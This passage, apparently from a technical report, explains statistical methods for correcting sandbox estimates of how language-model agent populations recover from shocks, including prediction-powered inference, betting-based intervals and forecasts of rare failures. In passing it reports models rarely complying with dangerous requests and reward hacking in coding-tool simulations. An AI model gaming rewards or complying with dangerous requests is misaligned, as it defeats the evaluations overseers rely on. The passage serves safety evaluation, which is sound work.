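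A prompt's format is an arbitrary detail in a simulation of people, but it is part of the live system in an agent population. An operator who knows the live prompts should copy them exactly into the sandbox. Randomizing the format makes sense only for agents whose prompts the operator can't see or whose owners may rewrite them.

Cost is a harder problem. According to *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, testing many prompts can become prohibitively expensive. The experimenter could reduce the cost by searching the range with cheap surrogates like Itkin's, then running the full language-model population in the combinations where the surrogates recover worst. The full population should also run in some randomly chosen combinations, because a surrogate may recover in conditions where the real agents would fail.

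## Correcting a sandbox estimate with live measurements

An operator can check a sandbox estimate by applying a few of the same shocks to the live population. The live results alone would give an unbiased estimate, but most operators can apply only a few live shocks, so the margin of error would be wide. Combining the live and sandbox results can narrow that margin.

### Prediction-powered inference

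In 2023 Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which combines many cheap predictions with a few expensive measurements. Here the predictions are sandbox results. The operator averages a large number of them, then adds the average difference between live and sandbox results in a few matched trials, where both populations face the same shock under the same conditions:

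estimate = (1/N) Σ_j f_j + (1/n) Σ_i (Y_i − f_i).

N is the number of sandbox-only trials and n the number of matched trials. Each sandbox result f and live result Y is 1 if the population recovers and 0 if it doesn't. The second term removes the sandbox's bias, however large, as long as the matched shocks are a random sample of the shocks of interest. The variance of the estimate is

σ²_f/N + σ²_(Y−f)/n,

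where σ²_f is the variance of the sandbox results and σ²_(Y−f) is the variance of the differences. With thousands of sandbox trials the first term almost vanishes, and the precision depends on the second.

Suppose a sandboxed population recovers from 90% of 1,000 shocks. In 20 further matched shocks, it recovers from 18, and the live population recovers from 15 of those 18 and neither of the other two. The live result minus the sandbox result is −1 in three trials and 0 in the other 17, so the difference averages −15 percentage points and has a variance of 0.15 − 0.15² = 0.1275. Adding this average to the sandbox's 90% gives a corrected estimate of 75%, with a standard error of √(0.09/1,000 + 0.1275/20), or about 8 points. The live trials alone would give a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/20), or about 10 points, and matching the corrected estimate's precision would take 29 live trials.

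The live average is also 75%, so the correction improves only the precision here. When the matched shocks are unusually mild or severe, the correction also changes the estimate. If the sandbox had recovered from all 20 shocks and the live population from 17, the live average would be 85%. But the sandbox normally recovers from only 90% of shocks, so these 20 would probably have been easier than usual, and the corrected estimate would still be 75%.

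### When the sandbox adds nothing

The gain in precision depends on whether the two populations fail after the same shocks. Suppose the totals are still 18 and 15, but the live population recovers from both of the shocks that the sandbox population does not recover from. The results then differ in seven trials instead of three, and the standard error rises to 13 points, larger than it would be using the live trials alone. When N is large, the correction helps only if the correlation between matched results exceeds σ_f/(2σ_Y). In the original example, the correlation is 0.58 and the threshold is 0.35.

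A sandbox in which every population recovers adds nothing either, because the formula then reduces to the live average. All 72 disturbed populations in Saab and Abdallah's harsher experiment recovered, so their results could not make a live estimate more precise.

Even a perfect copy of the live population can make the estimate worse if the operator runs it only once per shock. Suppose both populations have a 95% chance of recovering from half the shocks and a 55% chance of recovering from the other half. With one sandbox run for each of 20 matched shocks, random variation in the sandbox adds to random variation in the live trials, and the standard error is 12 points. If the operator repeats each shock many times in the sandbox and uses the share of recoveries as f, the standard error falls below 9 points.

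Another remedy is to multiply the sandbox terms by a weight λ, which is small when the sandbox predicts poorly. The best weight is the covariance of Y and f divided by the variance of f, but the operator has to estimate it from the same few live trials. As a result, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch*, weighting beats live trials alone for normally distributed results only if the correlation between Y and f exceeds 1/√(n−2), or 0.24 for 20 trials. Using the same trials to choose the weight and to estimate the margin of error also tends to make that margin too small. Splitting the trials in half avoids this, but raises the threshold to 0.35. In an illustration with yes-or-no results, weighting was the best method across the plausible range of prediction quality with 50 trials, but no single method was best across that range with 20.

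### Savings in robot experiments

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm, calling the method SureSim. The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each. They tested two policies, one that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and now had to handle other objects, and a general-purpose one with extra training on seven objects. The researchers used 60 matched trials and 700 to 2,100 extra simulated ones. For each real starting position, they averaged simulated runs from 20 slightly different positions.

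| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The policy in the bottom row scored 98% on average, so its real scores hardly varied, and the simulator's errors added more noise than the simulator removed. An operator whose live population nearly always recovers may face the same problem.

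For the tomato policy, the variances alone suggest a saving of almost half. The actual saving was smaller, probably because SureSim's intervals have to be wider to be valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, reported a much larger gain. They tested one policy in three sets of 20 matched trials, and its real success rate ranged from 55% to 75% across the sets. The correction cut the standard deviation between sets from 11.5 points to 2.6, and moved the 55% estimate to 66%, close to the 65% in a large real sample. But simulated and real results disagreed in 19 of the 60 trials. Given that disagreement, the variance formula implies that a set of 20 should have a standard error of about 12 points with the correction and 10 without it, so much of the improvement was probably luck.

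### Where live data can come from

The most direct source of live measurements is a small authorised shock. Software engineers call this practice chaos engineering, which Netflix pioneered. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (2025) proposes the approach for language-model agents, with shocks such as failed agents and delayed messages. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that disturbs messages between agents and calls to the model and other tools. The tool keeps aligned records of disturbed and undisturbed runs, but users still have to compare them by hand.

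*ChaosEater* (2025) says that engineers should ideally run such experiments in production but need to control the "blast radius", or how far the damage can spread. Safe shocks are therefore small and reveal little about large ones. If an operator flips 5 agents in 100 and the majority recovers every time, the largest survivable shock could still be 10 agents or 43. Repeated shocks can also change the population, because agents that remember one false price may check the next more carefully.

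Operators may also prefer to authorise shocks on quiet days, which would bias the correction. Suppose quiet and busy days are equally common, and the sandbox estimate of 90% is 5 points too high on quiet days and 35 points too high on busy ones. Live recovery then averages 70%, but matched trials on quiet days alone would give 85%. Choosing the shock times at random avoids this bias.

A staged release, in which only some agents receive a new version at first, is another source. Its main weakness is spillover, where agents with the new version affect those without it. Suppose a tenth of the agents in the two-option model receive a version with conformity strength β = 1.1, while the rest stay at 0.8. The average is 0.83, and the population returns to an even split with a return time of about 6. Both groups recover at the same rate because every agent follows the same overall majority, so comparing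 their return times would show no difference. After a full release, however, the population would never return to an even split.

Comparing separate clients, as described earlier, reduces spillover but leaves fewer independent comparisons, because each client counts only once. Switching the entire population back and forth between versions also keeps the versions from mixing, but agents may carry memories from one period into the next. Even without spillover, closer supervision during a pilot can hide failures, as Reid and colleagues warn.

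Studying naturally occurring faults adds no disruption, and these faults can be larger than any shock an operator would authorise. But they aren't a random sample. They may cluster on busy days, when recovery is also harder, and staff tend to notice the ones that last. If a population recovers from 80 of 100 faults, and staff record every failure but only half of the recoveries, the log will show recovery in 40 of 60 cases, or 67% instead of 80%.

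Live data from an earlier version can help correct a sandbox estimate before the new version has run live. To test their simulator of coding tools, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo parts of sessions from its own deployment, and the rates of different kinds of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. An operator could measure the sandbox's error for the current version in the same way and use it to correct the estimate for the next version. This works only if the error is the same for both versions, and the operator would need a few live trials after the release to confirm that.

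### Updating the estimate after every trial

Because live shocks are risky, an operator may want to check the estimate after each one and stop as soon as it is precise enough. But an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the number of trials is chosen in advance. If the operator keeps checking to decide when to stop, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, proposed using simulators to place imaginary bets on each real result. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, developed this into an interval that remains valid however often someone checks it. For every possible value μ of the live recovery rate, the method starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that μ is wrong. It chooses a stake λ before each live trial. After a result y (1 for recovery,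 0 for failure), it multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(y − μ).

If μ is the true rate, the bets gain nothing on average, and there is at most a 5% chance that the wealth will ever reach 20. The method therefore discards any μ whose wealth reaches 20. The remaining values form a 95% interval.

The simulators determine the stakes:

λ = κ(m − μ)/[v + (m − μ)²].

Here m and v are the mean and variance that a bank of simulators predicts for the live result, and κ, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the bets. After each trial, simulators that predicted the result well receive more weight in m and v. The bank could be one sandbox with many randomized settings.

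Suppose the bank predicts a recovery rate of 70%, so m = 0.7 and v = 0.21, and the method is testing μ = 0.9 with κ = 1. The stake is −0.8, so each failure multiplies the wealth by 1.72 and each recovery by 0.92. If the true rate is 90%, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 1.72 = 1, as it should be. After 15 recoveries and 5 failures the wealth is 4.3, which is too low to discard 90%. The method would discard it after a little over 40 trials if a quarter of trials continued to fail and the stakes stayed the same.

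If the bank had wrongly predicted 95%, the stake would have the opposite sign. Each failure would then destroy most of the wealth, and 90% would stay in the interval for much longer. Poor simulators can therefore widen the interval, but they don't weaken its 95% guarantee.

Unlike SureSim, the method needs no matched trials. Chen and Weng tested it on synthetic data and on robots, including a four-legged robot that had to stay stable after being hit by a swinging pendulum. Its intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of other methods, but only 32% narrower within the first 30 trials and 10% within the first 10. These averages leave out SureSim, which could run in only one of the tests.

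The guarantee assumes independent trials and a constant true rate. To meet these conditions in a pick-and-place test, Mahboob and colleagues switched the robot off and on for every trial and let it cool for at least a minute. Nobody can reset a live agent population this way. An operator can leave more time between shocks, but a model version is then more likely to change before the trials are complete.

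### Rare collapse

A good estimate of ordinary recovery says little about a shock from which the population never recovers. If the chance of collapse is p per shock, the chance of seeing none in n independent shocks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest collapse rate that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Shocks without a collapse | Highest compatible collapse rate |
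|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even a 1% rate may be unacceptable, because a population that faces 200 such shocks a year would have an 87% chance of collapsing at least once. The bounds are also too optimistic if the shocks are not independent, for example because they all hit the same population in the same week.

Prediction-powered inference can give false confidence when collapses are rare and there are few matched trials. Suppose the sandbox population collapses in 5 of 1,000 runs, and neither it nor the live population collapses in 20 matched trials. The difference between sandbox and live outcomes is then zero in every trial, so the estimated variance of the correction is also zero. The formula gives a live collapse rate of 0.5% with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, although the live trials are still compatible with a rate of 14%.

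### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic, developed a way to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may still comply one time in 10,000. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. They measure it for each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the share S of queries that score at least ψ approximately follows

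log S = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores, then extend the line to estimate how risky the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The line then gives these forecasts:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
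|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse tests. In their wider set of misuse tests, the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The study represented deployments with large sets of test queries, at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation.

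The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This assumption is harder to satisfy when agents interact, because one agent's output becomes another's input. An unusual message can lead to replies unlike any test query, and those replies can lead to stranger ones.

Interaction also undermines the formula for the overall risk. If query i has elicitation probability p_i, Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure as

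1 − Π_i (1 − p_i).

The product is correct only if the failures are independent. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in experiments with copies of an agent. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of posting a false price. The chance that most of them end up posting it depends almost entirely on how they are connected:

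| Relationship between agents | At least one agent fails | Most agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| All act independently | 9.5% | Practically 0% |
| All act identically | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| First failures are independent, then each leads 2.4 others to fail | 9.5% | About 8% |

The bottom row uses the earlier epidemic model. Measuring each agent's elicitation probability alone would not distinguish the three cases.

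An experimenter could avoid this problem by treating a whole population as the "query", because separate sandbox runs are independent even though the agents within each run are not. The experimenter would start the sandbox from many randomly chosen states, estimate the chance of collapse from each one, and extend the line to the number of states expected in live use. The sandbox would still need to cover live conditions, and the line could miss a threshold beyond the tested states.

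Such a study would also take a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues could calculate the elicitation probability for a specific text in a single pass through the model, but estimating a small chance of collapse takes many complete runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the computation needed for single models by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful outputs more often, then reweighting the results to estimate the original model's rate. Doing this for a population would mean reweighting every choice in a long chain of interactions, and small errors in the weights could accumulate.

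### Multiplying by a safety factor

Reid and colleagues offer a much simpler adjustment. The operator multiplies the simulated failure rate, p, by a safety factor, n, and uses the result as the estimate for the live deployment. A sandbox failure rate of 2% and a factor of 5 would give 10%. The operator needs no live trials, and the factor is a reminder that the sandbox may be too optimistic.

The factor is hard to choose. Reid and colleagues recommend a small one for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a larger one for a complex system, but they leave the size to the operator's judgement. In the OpenAI comparison of simulated and real misbehaviour, one kind of reward hacking would have required a factor of 21, whereas about 2.5 would have covered the worst error that remained with a perfect copy of the environment.

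Matched trials can suggest only a rough factor. In the example at the start of this section, the live population failed 5 times and the sandbox twice, a ratio of 2.5. One more sandbox failure would have reduced the ratio to 1.7, and one fewer would have raised it to 5. A factor measured for mild shocks may also be far too small for severe ones, especially if the live population has crossed a threshold that the sandbox has not.

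A safety factor also can't correct an observed rate of zero, since any multiple of zero is zero. The operator could multiply the upper bound instead. After 20 sandbox shocks without a collapse, a factor of 3 would raise the bound from 14% to 42%, which is more cautious but probably too vague to guide a decision. A factor of 10 would give 140%, which is impossible.

For rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer deliberate stress tests to many repetitions under normal conditions. An experimenter might add a malfunctioning agent, give agents contradictory goals or cut off a tool at the worst moment. A collapse in such a test shows the operator a specific weakness to fix before launch, but not how often the live population will collapse.
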